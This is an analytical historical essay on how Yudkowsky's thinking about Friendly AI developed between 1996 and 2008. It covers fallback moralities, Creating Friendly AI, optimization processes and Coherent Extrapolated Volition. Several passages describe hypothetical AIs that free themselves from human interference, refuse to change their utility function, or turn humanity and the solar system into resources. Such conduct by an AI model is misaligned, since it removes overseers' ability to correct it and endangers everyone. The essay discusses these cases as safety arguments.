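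The satirical post on grey goo quotes the Institute's October 2000 introduction to the Singularity. In that introduction, the Institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also addressed whether the resulting minds would be friendly to humanity, answering yes "with respect to our proposed AI design" and adding that the Institute would not exist otherwise. In 1996 Yudkowsky had answered a similar question with "of course", because of what he took intelligence to be. He was nearly as confident in 2000, but he now expected the AI to be friendly because of its design.

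He also dropped the open-source industry from his plan. By 1 September 2000 he had marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete, and in a note at the top of the page he wrote that a private team would build the seed AI. In his 2008 essays he lists this among the few things he changed after realising that AI could be dangerous. In the note he gave a different reason, that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources to build it, and he kept the open-source industry as a fallback in case building it proved harder than he expected. Nothing in the note suggests that he had come to think it unsafe to let everyone experiment.

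### What Brian Atkins would want

Yudkowsky still believed in 2000 that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. It followed that nobody could have a justified quarrel with the project, and this mattered to him, because he found the idea of people fighting over the Singularity unbearably stupid. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how he found an exception. His reasoning went like this:

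1. Some people might prefer an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless.
2. If life is meaningless, nothing is right, so it wouldn't be right to respect their preference.
3. But these people are alive now, and they have a motive to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wishes in the meaningless case.
4. Their opposition would get in the way of the project in the case where life does have a meaning, too.
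5. He therefore had a reason to give the AI a fallback morality.

He could have stopped at the second step, because he had earlier dismissed the meaningless case on the grounds that it didn't favour one choice over another. The third and fourth steps make that case relevant again, because living people will act on their wishes about it whether or not those wishes have any ultimate value. He could therefore accept the argument without giving up anything he believed.

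To avoid opposition, though, Yudkowsky could just as well have told people that the AI would spare them and then built it without a fallback. He rejected this when he thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute. Atkins would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless, and Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should never have cause to regret it. He compares the feeling to the Old Testament law against boiling a young goat in its mother's milk.

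He also had an argument for resisting the temptation to deceive people. He reasoned that humans are poor liars and that somebody might invent a reliable lie detector within thirty years, so he should live as if the whole world could hear his thoughts at any time. By 2008 his view was less extreme, but he still tried to be able to pass a future lie detector test on professional matters, at least when dealing with people who would also take one.

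Other people had already told Yudkowsky much the same thing, though in the essay the discordant note simply occurs to him. In March 1999 Fabulich had refused to support an AI that might break him down for spare parts. The next day den Otter wrote that he would ignore "objective morality" if it required him to die. Yudkowsky had treated these men as opponents in a debate. Atkins was a friend of the project, which probably made it harder for Yudkowsky to see Atkins's wish to live as a mistake to argue him out of.

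The essay's main lesson is that what Yudkowsky did next mattered more than why he did it. He had to work out how a programmer would write a morality into a machine, without relying on the machine to find some mysterious rightness for itself. He already knew some of the traps, such as assuming that labelling a piece of code "happiness" makes it about happiness. He got better at the problem with practice, just as someone who takes up the piano to impress a neighbour still learns to play. He sums this up as "Actions screen off justifications", borrowing the term "screen off" from probability theory. Once you know that he did the work, knowing his reasons doesn't help you further predict what he will learn.

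This is mostly right, but his reasons did shape what he set out to build. He thought his original theory was unlikely to fail, so he designed a morality that would take effect only if it did. Someone who started from den Otter's worry would have wanted a morality that also took effect when the AI announced that it had found the meaning of life.

### September 2000

The Extropians archive confirms the date and nature of the change. On 6 September a list member asked how an AI could stay focused on being friendly once it began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky replied that if there was no objective morality, the questions had no answers and would do no harm, and that if there was one, the AI would discard the suggestions it started with anyway.

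On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote that he now believed, "*unlike* my position of two years earlier", that programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there turned out to be no meaning of life. The AI would still develop interim goals and look for a meaning, but programmers who knew this could fit both kinds of goal into one coherent design. He called it a "split-case scenario":

| What the AI concludes | Design of 1998 | Design of September 2000 |
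|---|---|---|
| There is an objective morality | It follows that morality | It follows that morality and discards the default goals |
| There is no objective morality | It loses its interim goals and shuts down | It follows the default goals |

The new design does better only in the second row. The AI itself decides which row applies, so the fallback can't help in the most worrying case, where the AI confidently mistakes some other goal for objective morality and throws away the goals that were supposed to protect people.

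In 1998 Yudkowsky had feared that goals installed by programmers would conflict with the ones an AI reached by reasoning. He later worried less because he had made the same change to his own goals. He had once professed only interim goals, and had since added others for the case where morality is subjective. He thought that if he could hold both kinds without the added goals turning into interim ones, perhaps an AI could too. This gave him "some confidence", but it is weak evidence, since a human who started out caring about people would find it easy to go on doing so.

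He doesn't mention Atkins or a conflict of interest in this message. That isn't surprising on a public list, and it doesn't contradict the essay, but the story about Atkins still rests on Yudkowsky's memory. The message does support the essay's claim that he soon began to think seriously about the subject, because he announced that he would have to drop everything and write a web page about Friendly AI. On 6 November he admitted that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about it, mostly because he had taken objective morality as the default assumption. He said he had got over this and could now put everything in terms of cause and effect.

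### Creating Friendly AI

The web page became *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length document whose version 1.0 appeared on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky defines a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, and that continues to do so however far it develops beyond the point where it can make plans about the real world. He rules out any safeguard that relies on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because a machine that keeps improving will outgrow both. He also advises designers to assume that nobody will be able to restrain an AI by force.

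The design has a single supergoal, Friendliness. The AI pursues every other goal, called a subgoal, only because it expects this to serve the supergoal. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which rule prevents more accidents and direct the cars accordingly. It would favor one side of the road only as a means of preventing accidents, so it would switch if the evidence changed.

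In September 2000 a critic on the list argued that any intelligent system, even one without human emotions, may rebel if people obstruct its goals. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would free itself from human interference. But if its goal was to be friendly to humans, he said, it would remove the interference and not the humans. Removing interference would be a subgoal of friendliness, and a subgoal must never defeat the goal it serves. This is a good answer if the programmers have described friendliness correctly. If they have made a mistake, nobody can correct an AI that has freed itself from interference.

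Yudkowsky (2000) had raised another difficulty on 28 September in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*. An AI spends nearly all its time on tasks such as playing chess or rewriting its code, and these go much the same way whether its supergoal is friendly or hostile. It will therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals and almost nothing about the supergoal, which may stay simple and brittle. Yudkowsky asked whether a later version of the AI would give priority to the parts it understood best. One person replied in the thread that this would be welcome, because people should want the AI to work out its own goals, and a meaning of life, if the AI found one, would have to be able to overwrite whatever supergoal the programmers had chosen. Yudkowsky had expected much the same in 1998, but he now listed it as a possible problem.

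*Creating Friendly AI* tries to solve the problem by making the supergoal something the AI can learn about. Suppose a programmer tells an AI that controls traffic to reduce collisions between cars, and forgets cyclists. If the AI takes these words as the definition of its goal, it will always ignore cyclists. Under what Yudkowsky calls *external reference semantics*, the AI treats the words as evidence about something outside itself, which the programmer was trying to describe and may have described badly. It can then notice the omission and ask the programmer about it. *Shaper/anchor semantics* separates the particular judgements that programmers give the AI from the principles behind them, so that the AI can use the principles to correct the judgements. *Causal validity semantics* lets the AI treat its own construction as a possible source of error, so that it won't assume it must obey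 a typing mistake in its code.

In both the 1998 and 2001 designs, the AI was supposed to approximate a target outside itself. In 1998 the target was a fact about the universe, which Yudkowsky expected would motivate any superintelligence that found it. In 2001 the target was largely in human minds, and the programmers had to make the AI care about it. Bostrom had proposed a simple version of the later approach in 1999, when he suggested giving a superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its creators intended. Yudkowsky worked out far more of the detail but faced the same difficulty. An AI can use its goals to correct a mistake about cyclists, but it may not be able to correct a mistake in the part of its program that determines what counts as a correction.

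### The warning against picturing AI as human

About thirty pages of the document cover anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming that an AI would have human motives. Yudkowsky observes that people imagine AIs as enemies who might revolt, allies who might betray them, or comrades whose affection might fade. He traces these stories to evolved human social instincts. People resent an injury and hit back because ancestors who did so left more descendants. An AI has no such ancestors, so in his view it won't retaliate, put itself first or seize power for its own sake unless someone builds it that way or doing so serves its goals.

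This argument answers the fear of robot rebellions like those in films, which is mainly how Yudkowsky uses it. It applies equally to his earlier assumption that a more intelligent mind would develop a conscience as he had, because conscience in a machine needs a special explanation as much as spite does. He partly accepted this in 2001, when he wanted programmers to build the friendliness in.

He was more hopeful about how much understanding could achieve. Sceptics liked to describe an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, that converts the whole solar system into a computer to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out that the story is frightening only because listeners can tell that this would be unfriendly. If an AI fully understood how people make that judgement, he suggested, its designers might not have to compromise. But the AI in the story,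 like the paperclip machine, could understand this and still pursue only the proof. Understanding helps in Yudkowsky's design because the supergoal gives the AI a reason to use it.

### Room for objective morality

*Creating Friendly AI* doesn't deny that there is an objective morality. Near the beginning, Yudkowsky imagines a perfect Friendly AI, which would do the friendly thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that was. A "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them were wrong. If a later researcher wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a different and better philosophy, this AI could redesign itself along the same lines. People would trust its philosophy more than its programmers'. He stresses that he is describing an ideal and ignoring trade-offs, such as the possibility that an AI open to new philosophies may have a more fragile morality.

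An AI like this could adopt an objective morality if it found one, but under stricter conditions than in the split-case scenario of the previous September. The AI in that scenario would discard its default goals as soon as it discovered the truth. The ideal AI of 2001 had to keep matching the intuitive parts of friendliness, such as not killing off humans, even while it revised its philosophy. It also paid attention to what its programmers intended, including how independent of them they wanted it to become. In 1999 Yudkowsky would have let a superintelligence overrule humanity if it judged that to be right, but by 2001 he would have taken a conclusion that required killing everyone as a sign that something had gone wrong.

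In June 2002 Yudkowsky still left open the possibility of an objective morality, remarking in passing on a different mailing list that Friendliness could handle one too. He spent the rest of the passage on the case where there isn't one, which he had considered an unlikely contingency in 2000 but was now working on. He discussed whether an AI should then treat people's freedom as the central good and value life, truth and joy only because people are free to value them.

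### A line of retreat

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how the fallback made it easier for Yudkowsky to question his old theory of morality. In 2001 he was still presenting Friendly AI as an improvement to his old strategy. But the AI could now use the fallback if the theory was false, so he no longer felt that the world would end if he lost the argument. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, and never had to confess the whole mistake at once.

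In 2008 he regretted having found such a comfortable way out. Each time he changed his mind slightly, he could repair the arguments for what he was already doing. He thought he should have declared a "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire", his term for stopping completely and rethinking every belief that depended on the one that had failed. Almost everything else depended on his belief that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous.

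Gradual doubt may not have been Yudkowsky's mistake. Probability theory recommends moving from 10% to 20% as the evidence comes in, and people who wait for one great "Oops!" may wait a long time. The bigger problem was that his plans hardly changed. Even a 10% chance that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people was a strong reason to slow down and learn more, provided that learning more would help, and he had spent much of the year before June 2001 explaining how it could. In the invented figures above, this replaces the third option with the second, and hurrying is no longer the best choice.

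Instead, he went over his old arguments against restricting technology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, had recently warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, and had proposed relinquishment, which meant deliberately abandoning some lines of research. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky marks both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support for the right projects with a plus. In 2008 he still thought he had been right about most of the harm government control would do, but thought he had been wrong to expect much better of scientists and private companies.

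The fear of nanotechnology also gave Yudkowsky a respectable reason to keep hurrying. Bostrom had never accepted that a superintelligence would be good by nature, but he too argued for getting superintelligence early, in a 2002 paper that the satirical post on grey goo quotes. He wrote that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help protect them from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The post mocks this reasoning by multiplying a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of success by 10⁵² future lives to get a trillion lives, then asking for $3 quadrillion. This is a fair criticism of arguments that depend on tiny probabilities, but Yudkowsky's argument depended on a large one, a chance of at least 70% that humanity wouldn't survive. Its weakness was that he had little evidence for that figure.

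According to the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky never said in 2001 that he didn't know how to build a safe AI, or that the project wasn't ready to start coding. On 23 July 2001, less than six weeks after publishing *Creating Friendly AI*, the Institute formally launched development of Flare, a programming language that was the first stage of the plan he had marked as largely obsolete. Flare posed little danger, and the Institute cancelled it in 2003. But Yudkowsky remembers intending to start on the AI itself as soon as there was enough money, and even in 2002 he had not ruled out that his 1997 plan could have worked.

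## 2002 to 2004: the idea of an optimization process and the end of the old belief

In 2001 Yudkowsky regarded Friendly AI as a precaution. He thought that a programmer who couldn't tell whether one design would be friendly should choose another that he knew would be. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know that a superintelligence could be unfriendly and, for example, turn everything within its reach into paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalls how he became sure that one could. The idea that convinced him came partly from a paper he had written about intelligence and partly from a science fiction story that he still hadn't finished in 2008.

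### Evolution, intelligence and Emil Gilliam's question

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He wrote it as a chapter for a book on AI that came out only in 2007, but a draft was circulating by 8 April 2002, when Ben Houston sent comments on it to the SL4 mailing list.

The paper contrasts human intelligence with natural selection, the process that created it. Natural selection has no foresight. Suppose an eye needs five genes, each present in 20% of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) will have all five, so selection can't depend on complete sets. It has to spread the genes one at a time, and each must be useful alongside the ones already there. An engineer can imagine the finished eye and design all its parts together. People can also test a plan in their heads,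 while natural selection tests everything on living animals.

In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought this contrast was important, and he was annoyed when people called both processes "evolutionary". But he compared his younger self to someone who thinks all fruit is either apples or strawberries.

Emil Gilliam read the draft, noticed that Yudkowsky's view of AI closely resembled his view of human intelligence, and asked whether he was keeping too close to the human model. Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably couldn't build the alternative, which he called a "Completely Alien Mind Design", because they wouldn't understand it while building it. He later considered this an excuse. Someone who doesn't understand flight will suppose that every flying machine needs feathers, but someone who does can design many kinds.

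Gilliam's question was about engineering, but it was also relevant to the old belief, since a person who can only picture an AI as an improved human will probably also picture it reconsidering its aims.

### A device with no mind

The story involved a physical effect that reached backwards in time to force a particular event. To force event C, it also had to force an earlier event B that led to C, and a still earlier event A that led to B. Yudkowsky says the effect was something like the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device he describes in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

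The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you set it to heads and flip a coin, you will see heads. It can also work by degrees. Suppose it resets time in 99% of cases when the coin lands heads and in 1% of cases when it lands tails. The shares that survive are:

- Heads: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005
- Tails: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

Tails is now 99 times as likely as heads, although nothing in the device prefers tails.

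In the essay's main example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. You set the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. A human rescuer wouldn't think of this plan, because a rescuer wants her to live. The pump has no wishes of its own, and your setting didn't specify that she should survive.

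Yudkowsky could now compare human intelligence, natural selection and the device in his story. Only human intelligence is a mind or has foresight, but all three make certain outcomes far more common than they would otherwise be. For example, hardly any of the possible arrangements of a pile of bricks are houses, but builders regularly produce houses. He called anything that does this an *optimization process* and described it as squeezing the future into a narrow region of the possible.

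Yudkowsky had recently been hostile to general ideas of this kind. In the 2002 paper he admitted that he was "biased against the search for a single essence of intelligence" and blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything a mind does. The two positions are compatible, because the new idea describes what intelligence accomplishes and doesn't explain how to build it. As he pointed out there, you can know that a bicycle is made of atoms without knowing which atoms to use or where to put them. But if you know which outcomes a machine steers towards, you can predict a good deal about what it will do without knowing how it works.

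### Why the word "goal" misled him

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had collected 71 definitions of intelligence. Many AI researchers define it as solving problems or achieving goals, which sounds much like steering outcomes. Yudkowsky argues that the two ideas seem the same only in hindsight. People who hear the word "goal" imagine somebody who wants something. They can then ask whether the goal is good, and whether its owner is wise enough to judge it or might decide to change it. They can also imagine an AI realising that its goals aren't what its programmers meant.

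These ideas don't make sense when applied to the Outcome Pump. Nobody expects the pump to decide that heads is an unworthy goal, or to realise after the explosion that its owner wanted their mother alive. It would need an extra part to do either, and it doesn't have one.

Unlike the pump, an AI might know exactly what its programmers had meant, but it would act on this knowledge only if its design made it do so. The external reference semantics of 2001 was an attempt at such a design. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky had simply expected any sufficiently intelligent system to correct its goals.

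The pump doesn't refute that expectation by itself, because a critic could say that moral insight comes from thinking, which the pump doesn't do. Yudkowsky needed an example that thinks, and he got one by picturing an AI as a physical mechanism. Information comes in through its senses and instructions go out to its motors. Between the two, a model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a utility function scores the results. He concluded that such an optimizer could steer the future anywhere, given the right utility function.

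### One planner, two utility functions

Suppose a computer controls a dam that stands above a small town and supplies electricity to a distant city. A storm is coming. The computer can open the gates, half-open them or keep them shut, and it correctly predicts the results of each action. One possible utility function, Town, gives 100 points if the town stays dry and none if it floods. Another, Power, gives one point for each unit of electricity.

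| Action | Chance of a flood | Electricity | Expected utility under Town | Expected utility under Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gates | 1% | 20 | 99 | 20 |
| Half-open them | 10% | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Keep them shut | 60% | 100 | 40 | 100 |

The computer opens the gates under the Town scoring rule and keeps them shut under the Power rule. It makes the same forecasts and is equally good at choosing in both cases, so the difference comes only from the scoring rule.

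If the computer is given a better weather model, which shows that the chance of a flood with the gates shut is really 90%, the score for keeping them shut falls from 40 to 10 under Town but stays at 100 under Power. The computer can now predict more accurately what will happen to the town, but it still keeps the gates shut. It also has no reason to replace Power with Town. It would judge the change by how much electricity it produced afterward, and with Town it would open the gates and produce 20 units instead of 100.

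The example closely resembles RatioBot, the robot with a numbered list of outcomes that Bostrom had described to Yudkowsky in March 1999. Yudkowsky objected then that people don't work like that. Three years later he saw that a machine could work that way, and that this possibility was enough to make his belief in automatically good superintelligence false.

### What the design of 1997 would have done

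Yudkowsky then reconsidered his old design for an AI with no built-in goals. He concluded that, to the extent the design was coherent enough to discuss, the AI would have pointlessly wiped out humanity and turned everything it could ever reach without exceeding the speed of light into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". He doesn't give the steps in his reasoning, but they are fairly easy to reconstruct.

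The AI begins by searching for the goal that matters. To search, it has to think, which requires computers, energy and raw materials. These resources will probably also help it achieve the goal, whatever that turns out to be. It therefore has two reasons to gather them, but no reason yet to use them for anything except the search.

Suppose it has 100 units of resources and could double them every year. It considers three goals equally likely to be right: joy, knowledge and the "exotic knot of energy" that Yudkowsky mentioned in January 1999.

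- Spend everything on joy now: 100 × ⅓ ≈ 33
- Double the resources first, then spend everything on joy: 200 × ⅓ ≈ 67

Waiting is better even if the AI learns nothing during the year. A year later it faces the same choice with 200 units, and waiting is better again, by 133 to 67. The AI can keep waiting as long as there is anything left to convert. Farms, cities and human bodies contain useful materials, and the AI knows of no reason to leave them alone.

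The outcome depends on how the search ends. If the AI runs out of things to convert and still has three candidates, it might act on its best guess and fill the universe with whatever it believes is joy. If it becomes certain that no goal has any value, it shuts down and leaves all the computers and stored energy unused, which is close to the result Yudkowsky describes.

His verdict may be a little too definite. By 1999 he wanted the AI to start with beliefs such as "Don't harm humans", and it might have spared people while it still thought they could matter. But it would have held these beliefs only provisionally, and he had been content to let it reject them. Nothing in the design guaranteed that anyone would survive, and the AI would have endangered everyone by gathering resources long before it found an answer.

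### "I'm not ready"

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* begins with a man who had hoped to evolve an AI by using the right measure of fitness to select programs. When Yudkowsky persuaded him that this was dangerous, the man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky avoided saying the same about himself in 2002 because he thought it would be a kind of boasting. He also refused to take comfort in having had no code to run, since he had intended to write some.

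He decided instead to stop and say, "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet." He found this hard partly because it would lower his status. In his experience, people who wanted to build a general AI could win respect by writing code, or at least by saying that they would start as soon as they had the money. He saw no recognised position for someone who intended to build one but was still working out how. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book containing Yudkowsky's paper, commented that this position did have a name, theoretical AI research, and that many academics held it, though he conceded that Yudkowsky's motives were unusual.

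Yudkowsky thinks the deeper reason he didn't stop sooner was his old assumption that nothing could destroy the Future. He admitted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he still thought that a Singularity, if people survived to see one, would be too intelligent to go wrong. He had argued that the risk of a basic mistake was worth taking, but had never felt that the mistake could really happen. He now realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he had a good argument for his plan and his project was better than all the others. He decided not to go forward until he knew it was safe.

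Legg objected in the comments that anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race to build a powerful AI, and would also overlook problems that only a concrete design could reveal. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in finishing sooner if you don't know that the result will be good. Legg answered that if somebody else launches the first powerful AI, "it kills you just the same."

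Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Nesov gives a good reason not to launch a machine that you expect to be fatal, even if you are losing a race. Legg shows that holding back may not save you, so it could be better to make the likely winner's machine safer. Yudkowsky replied that this would be very hard late in development, because doing the right thing isn't a module that programmers can add to a finished AI. If he was right, anyone who wanted to help the winner would have to influence the design early.

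Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether he thought a human being could be 100% certain that a design was safe. He said he was asking instead for a precise statement of what friendliness is and a mathematical proof that the AI's starting program has this property, provided that the computer chips work correctly. This standard is demanding, but it falls short of certainty because a proof can't establish that the statement describes what people really want.

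Yudkowsky had not given up on building a superintelligence. In a message of 9 December 2002, quoted by a commenter, he wrote that he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement, his preferred route in 1996. He said they would need at least $100 million a year to get started and a way round the legal problems. He thought humanity was not attentive enough to support such projects, while "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computing power kept growing steadily.

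In 1999 Yudkowsky had been racing against nanotechnology. In 2004 he still had a deadline, but now because he worried that faster computers would let less and less skilful people build a fatal AI by trial and error, and would not help anyone build a friendly one. This was a reason to hurry with the theory, but not to start coding before he understood it.

### Two supports for the new standard

Yudkowsky suspected that his trust in the Future was left over from his religious childhood. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he recalls that as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family he assumed God would step in before things got too bad. Long after he stopped believing in God, he still felt that human extinction was "not allowed".

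He invented a thought experiment to get rid of this feeling. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that are either alive or dead, and simple rules about neighbouring squares determine which will be alive at the next step. A large enough grid could in principle contain thinking beings. If you ran it on a computer and some of them were suffering horribly, a just God might interfere with the computer. But what *would* follow from a given starting pattern under the rules is a question of mathematics, and not even God can change the answer. Nothing in the rules protects the innocent, and Yudkowsky argues that our universe is like this too. The argument is meant for people who rule out a catastrophe before estimating its probability, and it doesn't show that one is likely.

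He found his new standard for theories in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, a book by E. T. Jaynes. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* explains what impressed him about the book and opens with a puzzle. A mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. What is the chance that both are boys?

There are four equally likely families: two boys, an older boy and a younger girl, an older girl and a younger boy, and two girls. If you *asked* whether at least one was a boy and she said yes, three families remain and the answer is ⅓. But if she volunteered the remark, a mother with one of each might just as easily have mentioned the girl. The two mixed families then count for half as much:

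¼ ÷ (¼ + ⅛ + ⅛) = ½

Someone told Yudkowsky that orthodox statistics gives ⅓ in both cases, because it doesn't require guessing what the mother was likely to say. He replied that this answer does rely on a guess, because it assumes that a mother with a boy and a girl will always mention the boy.

Yudkowsky at first regarded probability theory as just a useful tool. Jaynes presented it as a set of laws. He showed that different legitimate methods always gave the same answer, and whenever someone got a different answer, he found the faulty step. Yudkowsky's theories of Friendly AI had been a collection of good ideas, as had the theories of the would-be AI builders he argued with, no two of whom agreed. He decided to accept a design only if he understood the problem well enough to see why it had to be done that way. None of his old theories came close to this standard, so he threw them out and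 began to study probability and decision theory.

He isn't sure whether he read Jaynes before or after he recognised his mistake. The story about the device made him see that his old design was dangerous, and he learned from Jaynes's book how much he would have to understand before trusting a new one.

### The new vocabulary in 2004

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which Yudkowsky published in May 2004, shows how far the idea of an optimization process had changed his language. Near the beginning, he apologises for still using the term "Artificial Intelligence" and says that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He repeatedly describes failure as a machine *tiling* the solar system, covering it with copies of some small thing. For example, an AI that has learned to make humans smile may acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy perfectly,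 and tile the solar system with them.

The designer's good intentions don't prevent this. In the document, he responds to people who ask what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He expects the solar system would end up covered with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worries more about brilliant, well-meaning academics, because their AI would be just as fatal and they are more likely to build one first.

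The document also changes where an AI should look for its aim. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. To help Fred, you should consider what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should similarly work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree.

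This still leaves some room for the old hope. If there is a moral argument so obvious that any open-minded human would accept it, the process should find it. In 1997 he had expected such an argument to persuade *any* mind, but by 2004 he expected it to persuade humans at most, and he doubted that it existed. He had also stopped expecting an AI to start from nothing, and wrote that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum."

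*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also contains a short confession, four years before the autobiographical essays. Yudkowsky writes that at sixteen he made a huge philosophical blunder about morality, which led him to think he just needed to create a powerful self-improving optimization process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty. "Optimization process" is his later wording, and at sixteen he wrote about "Powers" that would be ethical. It is easy to imagine a Power with a conscience, but few people would turn on an Outcome Pump without first checking what they had set it to do.

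### Minds that don't optimize

When *My Naturalistic Awakening* appeared on the blog in 2008, a reader called Roko welcomed its attempt to think of minds as physical systems, but thought that Yudkowsky had got carried away. Roko made three objections:

1. Not everything worth calling a mind is an optimization process of this kind. Roko's own mind wasn't.
2. A mind that already maximizes a utility function won't knowingly change it, but there was no evidence that other minds turn into maximizers when they rewrite themselves.
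3. Utility maximizers are easy to describe mathematically, but this is no reason to build one, especially if human values don't fit the mathematics.

A commenter called Shane, probably Legg, replied that Roko's mind surely tried to steer the future towards outcomes that Roko preferred. Roko agreed, but said that acting on preferences some of the time is different from having a utility function and always maximizing it. Another reader, Richard, asked for an example of a mind that wasn't a maximizer. Roko offered a program that forever switches its universe between the only two possible states, A and B. If one state were better, a maximizer would stay in it.

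Shane suggested a utility function that gives 1 to a history in which A and B alternate and 0 to everything else. The program maximizes this function perfectly. Roko, who had meant utility functions that score single states of the universe, answered that this trick works for any behaviour. Carl, another commenter, pointed out that the usual theories score whole histories, which makes sense because experiences such as pleasure take time.

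Roko was right that the trick is empty, because if you may choose the utility function after watching what something does, even a falling rock maximizes utility. A more useful test is to see how a system responds to an obstacle. If a fault stops the program from reaching A, it will keep giving the same command, whereas a capable optimizer would look for another route. Humans are somewhere in between. They get around many obstacles, but they have conflicting preferences. For example, if someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no set of scores can represent their preferences.

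Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He replied that not all minds are good optimizers, that humans in particular are "hacks", and that he had never regarded people as maximizers of expected utility. "Still," he added, "the insight is the insight." He had already written in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that human psychology isn't based on utility functions, so these concessions didn't change his position.

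The case against the old belief doesn't depend on the premise that Roko attacked. Yudkowsky had believed that *every* sufficiently intelligent mind would be good, so a very capable planner with the wrong utility function would disprove this even if most minds work quite differently. Minds that aren't optimizers may change their values more easily, as people do, but that doesn't support the belief without a reason to think the changes would make them better.

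Roko's other two objections matter more for predictions about real machines. If people can build highly capable AI that doesn't maximize anything, and if it stays that way as it improves, then the paperclip machine may be possible without being much of a threat. Some people reject the picture of an AI as a rational maximizer and think of values as a collection of "shards", such as caring about other people's welfare. In *ricraz's shortform*, a later discussion on the same site, ricraz criticised them for ignoring what he considered the most interesting question, which was how rational agents emerge from such collections.

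## 2008: the lessons Yudkowsky drew, and how well his account fits the documents

Yudkowsky wanted others to learn from his mistake, and he ends most of the essays with advice. He returns most often to four points.

Yudkowsky argues that you can't plan around something you don't understand. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says he once gave a mysterious answer to a mysterious question. He didn't understand morality in 1997, so he looked for a plan that would be right whatever morality turned out to be. This is too strong as a general rule, because a doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has can prescribe a drug that treats both. But the doctor knows what both infections are and how the drug affects each. Yudkowsky's list of possibilities left out a superintelligence that ignores morality, and he couldn't have noticed this without understanding the subject better.

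He also thinks that what you do matters more than why you do it. He had learned a good deal from reading neuroanatomy and designing a fallback morality, whatever his reasons for doing so. In the essay about Brian Atkins, he proposes testing your actions by describing them without the reasons and thinking again if they look bad. His own actions before 2000 would have failed this test, since he was trying to start a superintelligence as soon as possible without finding out what it would do.

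Yudkowsky admits that luck played a part, and says that if he had reached a true dead end, his readers probably wouldn't be hearing from him. This weakens the advice, because somebody who studied the same sciences for an equally bad reason and got nowhere would have no audience. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky's personality largely explained his wide reading, since many intellectuals struggle to stay on one topic. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't say this was wrong. He called his wide reading a lucky mistake.

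Yudkowsky's advice to admit one large error at once comes from his experience in 2001, when he kept adjusting his plans to fit his growing doubts. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* says people do this to avoid wasting effort on constant changes of plan, and to avoid the humiliation of giving up a position they have defended in public. If they change their minds in small steps, nothing shocks them into asking what else has to change. Yudkowsky, for example, went on assuming that scientists should share everything. He hadn't yet heard that the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had argued over early results on nuclear fission, which Szilard wanted to keep secret and Fermi was inclined to publish.

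Finally, he tells readers to judge their own ideas as severely as they judge other people's. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls that his ability to find flaws drove him strongly, and that he even had a personal philosophy of why this was good. He knew that hypotheses must be testable and that he mustn't rationalise. By his own estimate he reasoned far better than most people, but "Nature isn't grading us on a curve," and one bad influence on his thinking was enough to cancel these advantages. He also says that many of his mistakes came from seeing someone else's stupidity and going too far in the opposite direction, as he did when he refused to define intelligence.

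### The people he hoped to persuade

The would-be AI builders Yudkowsky wanted to reach gave him various reasons for not working on safety. Some said the problem was too hard, though they thought they were clever enough to create a mind. Others said there was no time, because humanity might destroy itself before anyone finished. He dismissed the second group as people who "just basically aren't interested in the problem".

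A later reader called this unfair. The reader had once used the same argument, despite being very interested in the problem, because they hadn't yet seen what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky's own history supports the reader. In 1999 he too wanted to hurry, because he feared a nanotechnological war, and he was clearly interested in superintelligence.

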